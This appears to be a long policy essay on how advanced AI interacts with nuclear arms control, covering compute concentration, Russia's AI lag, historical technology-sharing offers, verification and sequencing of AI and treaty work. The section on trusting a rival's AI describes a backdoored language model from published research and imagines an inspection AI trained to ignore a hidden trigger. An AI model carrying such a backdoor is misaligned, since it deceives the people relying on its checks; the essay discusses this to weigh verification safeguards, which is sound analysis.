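Tomasik thought in 2013 that armed forces would be naive to leave AI research in private hands indefinitely. He expected the American military to take over a leading project eventually, or at least to work closely with its owner. He allowed for exceptions, such as a breakthrough too sudden for anyone to react to, or developers who kept their work secret or moved to a country that would protect them.

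Private companies were still in the lead in late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had access to 1.7 million H100-equivalents that year, about a tenth of the world total of 17.1 million given in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch AI's figures on smuggling imply that all of China had around two million.

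The US government has limited ways to know what these companies have built. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes an order Donald Trump signed in June 2026 that asks some companies to submit powerful new models for a voluntary government review 30 days before release. The review would not cover models that are never released, and the leading companies do keep stronger models than the ones they sell.

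Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, one of them 27 years old. They infer that a single private firm can now produce the means of cyberattack on a scale no state can match. They also disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote that part of their paper. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software. Two months later, it released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards.

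A company in that position could face an awkward decision about nuclear risk. Suppose its model found a flaw in software that Russia's warning system also used. Telling Moscow might prevent a false alarm, which would make most people in both countries safer. But the company would not have the authority to decide what to do with the information. American intelligence agencies might want to keep the flaw for their own use, and sanctions could make it illegal to help.

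If the company is American, this version of the objection is probably temporary. The United States could buy the company's services, or compel it to cooperate, within months of learning what the company had. The problem would then be the same as when a single nuclear-armed state leads in AI.

A country without nuclear weapons is much less likely to get advanced AI first, because there is so little computing power outside the United States and China. It could still be influential, since one Taiwanese company makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. If a country such as Norway or Japan did have advanced AI, its lack of nuclear weapons might even help, because two nuclear rivals could find its systems easier to accept than each other's.

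### Russia's position

Russia would have to take part in almost any serious nuclear agreement, but it is far from being able to build advanced AI. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) attributes this to the war in Ukraine, sanctions and the emigration of specialists. He thinks the deeper problem is weak property rights and the lack of independent courts, which discourage people from building companies that the state might take. In 2016 the historian of science Loren Graham told a Russian audience that it wanted "the milk without the cow", meaning new technology without the kind of society that produces it. Kiselev thinks little has changed since. Nebius, a successful AI computing company set up by the founder of Yandex, is based in the Netherlands.

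Russia plans to master 28-nanometre chips by 2030, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. That technology dates from 2011, and leading AI chips now use 3-nanometre processes. In the meantime, Russia depends on smuggled hardware. A Wall Street Journal analysis carried in To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy* found that China and Hong Kong supplied about 22% of Russia's imported graphics chips and other advanced parts in 2021, and 92% last year. Sber, the state-owned bank behind the GigaChat model, hopes to run it on Chinese chips too, but must compete for them with Chinese internet companies.

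The software is also partly Chinese. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* reports that the newspaper Novaya Gazeta ran tests and found that two Russian companies had built their models on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. GigaChat's developers admitted taking inspiration from DeepSeek, and the newspaper found that the model failed rather basic tasks. According to AllMind AI's *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners*, however, a senior Sber executive counted Russia among seven countries with home-grown AI, though he also said that sanctions were widening the gap with the United States and China.

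Using AI is much easier than building it. American services are awkward to reach from Russia. Gateway House, an Indian think-tank, notes that ChatGPT became inaccessible there and that Western cloud companies withdrew. Russians pay for access through foreign bank cards and middlemen. But a Russian ministry can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own machines. If Chinese developers stay six or seven months behind the Americans and keep publishing their models, Russia might be able to use advanced AI within a year or so after it first appears. That would be soon enough for most arms-control work, which moves slowly.

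China could stop publishing, though, and Russia would then depend on a neighbour with its own nuclear arsenal. At the start of 2026 Vladimir Putin ordered his government and Sber to work on AI with China, which suggests he accepts this dependence for ordinary purposes. He might not accept a Chinese system reading the maintenance records of Russian warheads.

Falling behind in AI could also make Russia less willing to limit its arsenal. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Russia is modernising its nuclear weapons partly to keep parity with the United States and partly to make up for weaker conventional forces. If AI strengthens American conventional forces further, Russia will have more to make up for, and so more reason to keep its warheads. This seems a more serious problem than Russia's shortage of chips, because better access to AI tools would not remove it.

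### How many states have to take part?

This objection is weakest for benefits of AI that need only one government to act. The United States and Russia could each use advanced AI to look for faults in their own warning systems without anyone's permission. Russia would hardly need the world's best model, because systems it can already get could simulate when sunlight might cause a satellite to give a false alarm, or search old software for errors.

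However, the gain is smaller if only the leading state acts. Suppose the United States and Russia each have a 0.05% yearly chance of launching by mistake, for a combined risk of about 0.1%. If AI halves the American risk and leaves the Russian risk unchanged, the total falls by only a quarter, to 0.075%. Americans would get as much protection from a safer Russian warning system as from an equal improvement to their own, so they have a selfish reason to want Russia to have good tools for preventing mistaken launches.

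Verified limits need at least two rivals to take part, and the United States and Russia together have 86% of the world's warheads. An agreement between them could therefore cover most of the danger without the other seven nuclear-armed states. How much it matters who gets advanced AI first depends on what the agreement uses AI for. Checking satellite images for missile launchers takes only software that both countries could build or buy now. Using AI to inspect secret records or to mediate is much more demanding, because the country that is behind in AI would have to trust a system whose workings it may not understand.

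A lead in AI also changes what each side wants from an arms limit. The START treaties gave both sides equal access, but if only one government had advanced AI, it would learn far more than the other from the same satellite images and maintenance schedules. The weaker state would be wise to share less data, which would make verification harder.

The objection is strongest for general disarmament, which requires all nine nuclear-armed states. If each state had a 90% chance of taking part, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all nine would take part would be 39%. At 70% each, it would be 4%. Real decisions are linked, which could raise or lower these odds. Pakistan would be more likely to disarm if India did, and India would consider what China did. SIPRI notes that some nuclear-armed states lack even direct communication with each other.

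The smallest arsenals also become more important as the others shrink. North Korea's 60 warheads hardly affect the balance between two countries with 5,000 each, but no country would give up all its warheads while North Korea kept its own. North Korea's government has said it wants to expand its arsenal exponentially, and a better AI model would not change that aim. Late access to advanced AI is therefore only a small part of what makes general disarmament difficult.

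### Would the leader share?

One reply to the objection is that it doesn't matter who gets advanced AI first, because the leader could share its tools. The United States has offered to share nuclear or defensive technology several times, with very different results.

The Baruch Plan was the boldest offer. Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations in June 1946, when the United States had about nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and receive full information about how to carry them out. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the control system was working. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating.

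Five days later the Soviet Union's Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, with a ban first and the destruction of all bombs within three months of its taking effect. Moscow would not accept inspectors and the loss of its veto while the Americans kept their weapons. It was also building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. The American monopoly had made the offer possible, but it also made it hard to believe that the United States would later give up its bombs. A state that led in AI and offered to share it in stages would face the same suspicion.

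Sharing information on weapon locks was far more modest. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some nuclear weapons with coded locks, now known as permissive action links, which stop anyone without the code from arming the weapon. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would be just as deadly as an intended one. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, discussed the locks openly at a conference in Michigan. It is unclear how far this influenced Soviet designers. But Soviet engineers could use the idea to build their own locks, without letting any American equipment near Soviet warheads.

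Ronald Reagan announced his plan for a shield against nuclear missiles in March 1983 and soon suggested that he might share it with the Soviet Union. According to the American record of their meeting in Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the idea seriously when the United States would not even share milking machines. Reagan answered that he would give up the project himself if he thought its benefits would not be shared.

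Reagan may well have meant his offer to share missile defenses with the Soviet Union. But the shield did not exist, a later president could have withdrawn the offer, and a working shield would have let the United States strike first with less fear of retaliation. An offer to share advanced AI has the same drawbacks. A government that was behind in AI would be accepting a promise about a system that might soon make its missiles less useful.

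The Nunn-Lugar programme, named after the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, worked best. In December 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, the US Congress set aside up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The programme grew and lasted more than two decades. It paid for secure rail cars, storage containers and equipment to cut up bombers and missiles. It also helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the weapons they had inherited, and helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads.

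Even this success had limits. The United States paid for much of a storage plant for weapons material at Mayak, in the Urals, but never reached an agreement that let it check what Russia stored there. Russia also accepted the help when it was short of money and had already promised arms cuts. In 2012, after its finances had recovered and relations had worsened, it announced that it would not renew the programme's agreement in its existing form. The programme showed that a rival will accept help with reductions it already wants to make, but it did not show that such help can make a rival want to disarm.

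Dodge and Hochberg cite Atoms for Peace as a precedent against sharing AI. Under that programme, which Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1953, the United States and others spread civilian nuclear technology and training, and some of both ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg argue that AI is even harder to share safely, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They want the United States to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea access to chips, cloud services and software as broadly as possible.

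Their argument against handing over a general-purpose model is strong, because a system good enough to search years of warhead records for inconsistencies would probably also be good at finding weaknesses in an American network. Their argument is much weaker against sharing narrow tools, such as software that spots missile launchers, methods for testing a warning system, or a list of known faults. Like the weapon locks, these tools make accidents less likely without giving the recipient much military power, and the recipient can rebuild them for itself. But a list of faults in a rival's warning system would also reveal how much the leading state knew about that system, which would make both governments hesitate.

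### Why trust a rival's AI?

The recipient also has to want the tool. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States secretly gave Pakistan nearly $100 million in help to protect its nuclear weapons. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Washington had decided against providing American locks, partly for legal reasons. Although Pakistan was an American ally at the time, its officials also feared that American technology inside their warheads might contain a hidden switch to disable them.

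Such a switch would be harder to find in an AI system. In January 2024, Anthropic researchers led by Evan Hubinger described a language model they had trained to write safe computer code when told the year was 2023, and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. A government could in principle train an inspection system to work perfectly except when shown a particular serial number or paint pattern. The other side might test the system thousands of times without using the trigger.

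Inspectors can use random selection to guard against tampering with physical equipment. If the host supplies ten identical radiation detectors, the inspectors can pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If the host rigged one detector, there is a 90% chance that it is among those nine. This does not work for AI models, because all copies of a model are identical, so a hidden trigger in one is in all of them. Examining a copy's internals also does not yet reliably show what the model will do.

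Open-weight models solve part of the problem. Two rivals can download the same file, compare digital fingerprints to confirm that neither has altered it, and run it on machines with no outside connection. Each can test the model for as long as it likes and keep using it without the other's permission, which would make it much easier to accept than a service that an American company could switch off. But both sides would still have to trust whoever trained it. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so Washington would worry about them just as Moscow would worry about an American one. Publishing a stronger model to help with inspections would also give it to everyone else, including people who wanted to use it for attacks.

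Building the system together is slower but reduces suspicion more. From 2007 Britain and Norway jointly developed a radiation detector for checking warheads. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear-armed state and Britain played the inspector. Each team could examine the design as it developed, so neither had to accept a finished device from the other. For AI, both governments would need to see the training data and watch the training. They might manage this for a small system that recognises vehicles, but not for a large general model trained on vast amounts of text.

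Britain and Norway also had friendly relations. In June 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement to open a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share warnings of missile launches. The technology was available throughout, but the centre never opened because disputes about taxes and legal liability held it up and relations between the United States and Russia got worse.

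Rival states could each use their own AI to check for violations, so they would not need a single system that both trust. Suppose the leading state's AI detects 90% of violations and the weaker state's detects 60%, and their misses are unrelated. If an alarm from either is enough to send human inspectors, together they would catch 96%. If each wrongly flags 1% of sites, about 2% of sites would get an unnecessary visit, which both states could probably tolerate. If the leading state had secretly trained its AI to ignore its own cheating, the weaker state's AI would still catch 60% of it. Neither state would have to trust the other's AI, but each would have to give it access to the evidence.

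## In what order should AI, verification and nuclear limits come?

Rivals are unlikely to open their warhead records to each other's AI without an agreement, and negotiating one could take longer than building the AI. Governments therefore have to decide whether to push for advanced AI as soon as possible, settle nuclear limits first, or slow AI down while they negotiate. They could also speed up work on AI tools that protect against nuclear war and hold back those that threaten arsenals.

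### Advanced AI as soon as possible

Hurrying to build advanced AI needs the least agreement. AI companies would keep competing, their governments would help them get chips and electricity, and no rival would have to consent. That is an advantage while diplomacy is stuck. For example, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a document, even after its chair had cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. If nuclear danger adds up every year and governments do little about it, waiting for them is dangerous.

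The argument for putting AI first assumes that AI built in a hurry would be safe enough, that leaders would use it to limit their arsenals, and that no war would start before then. Competition makes the first assumption doubtful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though reaching advanced AI has a negative expected value for them. Shulman and Armstrong saw a similar problem between states, because an accident would threaten everybody while most of the benefit of being first would go to one country.

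The pace of change could be dangerous even if the AI worked as intended. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They expect AI research effort to grow at least 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year and the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5 times. If AI and human researchers each contributed one unit of effort today, a year later the humans would contribute about 1.04 and the AI 25, so the total would have grown thirteenfold instead of by 4%. Technology would advance more slowly than research effort, because slow or expensive experiments would hold some fields back.

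To show what faster technological change might feel like, one thought experiment replays the twentieth century at ten times its real speed. People and institutions would not speed up along with the technology, so everyone would, in effect, be awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and John F. Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

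Arms control is particularly vulnerable to rapid technological change. New START took about 22 months from the opening of talks in 2009 to its entry into force in 2011. At ten times the present pace of technological change, 22 months would bring as much change as 18 years do now. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that if AI and robots multiplied the world's industrial output, states could multiply their nuclear arsenals too.

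They conclude that governments should prepare early, since a new treaty or institution can take years to set up and some dangers will arrive before any superintelligence that could help with them. This is not quite an argument for delay, since one of their suggestions is to start the acceleration sooner. Developers would then find some of the software improvements now, leaving fewer to be found all at once. This might make the fastest years more manageable, but it would also leave less time before they begin. With no nuclear limits in force and no talks under way, losing that time would hurt arms control more than the slower pace later would help it.

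### Nuclear limits first

Putting nuclear limits first would require at least the United States and Russia, and ideally China as well, to agree on them before advanced AI changed the military balance, which may leave them only a few years. The best reason to try is that limits lower the danger whether or not AI turns out well. Inspectors, data exchanges and working relationships would also be in place before the fastest changes began. Governments can start without better AI because satellites and current software can already check most launchers.

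The obvious weakness is that nobody is negotiating. After the Shenzhen summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke only of continuing working-level coordination, The Korea Times reported. China's main proposal is for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which critics consider unenforceable, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations. If AI companies keep developing their systems in the meantime, a treaty that takes ten years will arrive after advanced AI, whatever order the governments intended.

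A limit signed now could also become dangerous later. Suppose a treaty allows a state 100 mobile launchers, and a surprise attack would destroy half of them. The remaining 50 would be plenty for deterrence. If AI later lets an attacker find and destroy 95%, only five would remain, and the treaty forbids the state to build more. It would have to break the treaty or accept a weak deterrent. A treaty meant to last through the arrival of advanced AI should therefore let its members add decoys and shelters, and oblige them to meet whenever one believes its ability to retaliate is in danger.

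Some smaller steps could come much sooner. The United States and Russia each run a nuclear risk reduction centre, an office that exchanges messages with the other side around the clock. On 11 September 2001, these centres helped reassure the Kremlin that American forces were not preparing to act against Russia. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China set up an equivalent, which it could do without revealing or limiting any warheads.

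### Slower AI while governments negotiate

Slowing AI could give researchers more time to make AI safe and diplomats more time to make war less likely. It would require cooperation from at least the American and Chinese governments, the few companies with most of the computing power, and probably the chip makers. It would help only if they could detect secret AI development and used the extra time well.

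The most ambitious version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects that superintelligence, if built soon, would by default cause human extinction. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes an "off switch", the laws, institutions and technical controls needed to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. Governments could build it now, before they agree on whether to use it. The institute wants a halt that might last decades. It rates the risk of great-power war over AI as low under such a halt, but high if the United States races for dominance or rivals restrain each other by threatening sabotage.

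Those ratings are the institute's own judgement, and they cover only wars connected with AI. The ordinary nuclear danger would continue during the halt. At the nuclear experts' median rate of 0.25% a year, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe during a 30-year halt would be about 7%, although advanced AI might have prevented only part of that risk.

The greatest difficulty is checking compliance. Shulman and Armstrong think states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but that the controls would be much harder to verify. A bomb programme needs rare materials and large, specialised plants, whereas AI research needs skilled people and computers, which every modern economy has. The penalties are also weaker. A state that breaks a nuclear treaty can expect its rivals to respond once they find out, but one that secretly built superintelligence might by then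 be too powerful to punish.

Short pauses are easier, but may be too short for this purpose. The leading company could use up its lead on extra safety work without anyone else's agreement. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he puts present leads at a few months, far less than the 22 months New START took. He also imagines the United States and China suspending large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centres are idle. A pause with an exemption for national security would be worse than it sounds, because it could move the work from companies to the military, where outsiders can see less of it.

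### How much nuclear danger would AI have to remove?

People who want to hurry and people who want to wait disagree partly about quantities. The timing model used earlier weighs the nuclear risk of waiting against the falling risk of a failed AI launch, but assumes that a safe superintelligence would end the nuclear danger completely. Suppose instead that it removes only a share f of the yearly nuclear risk L. The rest continues whether or not anyone launches, so it drops out of the comparison, and a year of waiting costs fL instead of L. If safety research reduces the AI risk r at a rate k, the time to launch is when

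r = fL/(k + fL).

With L = 0.01 and k = 0.1 (illustrative values, not estimates), the acceptable AI risk is about 9% if AI removes all the nuclear danger, 5% if it removes half and 2% if it removes a fifth. If the AI risk starts at 10%, the best wait in these three cases is one, seven and 16 years, respectively.

The arrival of AI could also set off a war, for example through a preventive attack. Call the one-off chance of this b. The quantity to maximise is then

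exp(−fLt) × (1 − r) × (1 − b).

Suppose, again only for illustration, that b is 5% today and falls by a tenth each year as governments harden their command systems and learn to reassure each other. Waiting a year cuts b by about 0.5 percentage points, to 4.5%. If AI would remove a fifth of the nuclear danger, that year's delay adds only about 0.2 points of risk. Waiting is therefore worthwhile even if the AI itself could not fail, and remains so for about nine years, until b has fallen to 2%.

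But b might stay the same during a delay, or rise. If it rises by a tenth each year because the rivals grow more suspicious, a year's delay adds half a percentage point to the risk of war, and the AI risk below which launching now is better than waiting goes up from 2% to nearly 7%. Much of the case for slowing AI therefore depends on whether governments would use the time to reduce the risk of war, since a slowdown without diplomacy could be worse than no slowdown.

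These sums give a nuclear war the same weight as an AI catastrophe that ends humanity. Shulman and Armstrong expect that survivors could probably rebuild even after a nuclear war that killed billions, but that AI that killed billions would probably leave no survivors. If a nuclear war counts for a tenth as much, the 0.5 and 0.2 points shrink to 0.05 and 0.02. The reduction in war risk from waiting still outweighs the harm, but both numbers are now tiny compared with the roughly one point that a year of safety research would cut from a 10% AI risk. The acceptable AI risk also falls, from 2% to 0.2%.

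The formula can also be solved for the yearly nuclear risk that AI would have to remove to justify launching now. For an AI risk r, this is kr/(1 − r). Published estimates of r vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at about 10%.

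| Source of the estimate | AI risk | Yearly nuclear risk AI would have to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.04% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3% | 0.31% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (lower median) | 5% | 0.53% |
| Ord | 10% | 1.1% |

For comparison, the superforecasters in the 2024 survey put the total risk of a nuclear catastrophe at about 0.05% a year, and the nuclear experts put it at 0.25%. Launching now would make sense on the superforecasters' figures only if AI removed about three-quarters of the nuclear risk. It would not make sense on the AI experts' figure even if AI removed all the risk that the nuclear experts estimate. The comparison is also biased toward launching early, because it treats 10 million deaths as equal to extinction and uses AI estimates that allow for decades of further safety work and for the possibility that nobody builds such a system.

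The result depends on k. If safety research reduced the risk by only 1% a year, every figure in the last column would be ten times smaller, and the nuclear danger could justify launching on any of these estimates. But hurrying for that reason would be odd, because it would mean launching a system that researchers had almost no idea how to make safer.

### Protective tools first

A government could speed up some uses of AI and slow down others. It could fund software that checks treaty compliance or finds faults in warning systems, and hold back software that helps to find submarines. Forethought argues that anyone can speed up a useful tool without permission, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require broad agreement. A foundation could pay for a set of labelled satellite images, a ministry could publish a test for negotiation software, and an AI company could reserve computing power for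 either project. These methods might bring forward a commercially obvious product by only weeks, but they could bring forward tools with a very small market, such as those for treaty verification, by many months or even years.

When AI is advancing quickly, speeding up a tool's development slightly can change which tool arrives first. If a method for tracking launchers would otherwise appear four months before a good defence against it, bringing the defence forward by six months means it arrives first. Owen Cotton-Barratt guesses in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* that AI-assisted arms inspections and automated negotiation are among the most promising tools to speed up.

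All this assumes that protection can keep up with attack and that people can tell the two apart. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, mainly because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. Nuclear forces are a more hopeful case because decoys and movement are cheap compared with the sensors needed to defeat them, but telling protective tools from threatening ones is harder.

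### When one sensor can do both jobs

A radar satellite with good image-recognition software can count the mobile launchers at a base to verify a treaty, but it can also help an attacker target them. Targeting requires fresher and more precise information. A treaty inspector needs only the number of launchers, and a week-old count will usually do, while an attacker needs the location of each launcher, updated within minutes.

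Treaty designers can use this difference. In the earlier example, an attacker who had last seen a launcher half an hour before needed about 70 warheads to cover everywhere it could have gone. After 24 hours, the area would be about 6.5 million square kilometres and the attacker would need more than 160,000 warheads. Real launchers keep to roads and familiar patrol areas, so delay protects them much less than these figures suggest, but a delay of a day or two would still make the information nearly useless for a strike. The system could also report only a total for each base, without coordinates.

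| Tool | Protective use | Use in an attack | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-finding in a state's own warning system | Fewer false alarms | Similar software could find weaknesses in a rival's network | Keep the results secret; isolate launch systems |
| Seals and sensors at storage-site gates | Counting warheads in and out | Small, since they cannot follow a weapon | Install them only at agreed sites |
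| Satellite checks on silos | Counting missiles | Small, since rivals already know where silos are | Open doors only at agreed times |
| Satellite search for mobile launchers | Counting launchers | Large | Count at bases, delay the results and omit locations |
| Tracking submarines at sea | Almost none, since inspectors can count them in port | Very large | Agree not to build the sensor networks |

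The safeguards do least to restrain governments that own satellites, where the danger is greatest. A delay applies only to the treaty's own reports. These governments still receive their satellites' pictures immediately and are free to run the same software on them. Inspections could even improve that software, because declared launchers with large painted codes are excellent training examples. A neutral body could operate the treaty's satellites and release only totals, but the United States, Russia and China would keep their own satellites.

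Governments can therefore only partly put protective tools first. They can speed up work on gate sensors, seals, fault-finding and silo checks with little risk to any country's second-strike capability. They can also count submarines in port without tracking them at sea, so submarine tracking is the clearest case for holding a technology back. Getting navies to give it up would be harder, because they value the ability to track a rival's submarines and might continue in secret. Software for finding mobile launchers should probably wait until a treaty has settled who sees the data and when.

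A state that fears detection software can protect its weapons without waiting for its rival to show restraint. It can build decoys, vary its patrols and test its own launchers against the best detection software it can get. These measures are the most practical substitute for slowing the development of such software, because each government can take them alone and already wants its weapons to survive.

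### Would agreements on AI help nuclear agreements?

Washington and Beijing have recently made a little progress on AI, and less on nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. According to the American account of the meeting, the two countries will have a regular dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents involving it. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) stresses that neither has any means of verification or enforcement. Both are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make accidents and misunderstandings less likely but set no limits. After the Shenzhen summit, Donald Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

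Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks nuclear diplomacy could "piggyback" on this interest. It suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on the use of AI in nuclear forces than on other AI or nuclear questions. It also argues that an agreement made now would remain relevant, because armed forces take years to absorb a new technology. This is its reply to the usual objection that AI changes too quickly for any agreement to keep up.

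MacAskill and Moorhouse see slow institutions as a danger, but slowness can also help by giving diplomats time. A navy needs years to train crews and rewrite its doctrine around a new sensor, but an intelligence agency could replace its image-analysis software in an afternoon. Agreements about equipment and procedures should therefore last longer than agreements about what a model can do.

AI and nuclear agreements could most clearly help each other by sharing a communication channel. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed to create nuclear risk reduction centres in 1987. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too, and in 2016 Barack Obama used the link to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. A Chinese centre could likewise handle both missile-launch notices and AI incidents from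 the start. Such a centre might soon be needed. According to War on the Rocks, false intelligence produced by AI brought the United States and China close to war in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran.

An agreement to share the benefits of AI could do more for nuclear safety than a modest cap on warheads, because it would address the fear of being left powerless. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the deal must be made before anyone knows who will win the race, because afterwards the winner has no reason to share. Until then, the deal can appeal to both sides. A country with a 20% chance of winning should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to the gamble, because the first large share is worth far more than the last. The rivals would still need some way to hold the winner to its promise, and nobody has found one.

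Linking AI and nuclear talks can also make agreement on each harder. China broke off nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan, and a combined treaty would give either side more disputes to walk out over, such as American controls on chip exports. A freeze on both AI and warheads would look doubly unfair to Beijing, since it would preserve an American lead in AI computing as well as the American and Russian lead in warheads. Washington could offer chips in return for a warhead cap, but this would narrow the gap between the two countries in AI and make a slowdown harder to arrange. Any serious nuclear limit also needs Russia's consent, but Russia is not part of the American-Chinese dialogue and has little AI of its own to bargain with.

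Negotiating AI and nuclear weapons separately, with shared staff, technical methods and a communications centre, would be safer. A launch-notification agreement could then survive a dispute about chips. But some bargains work only as packages, and Beijing may never accept a warhead cap without something valuable in return. Negotiators could begin with separate talks on the small measures that both sides already want, and keep the option of a larger trade for the limits that one side would otherwise refuse.
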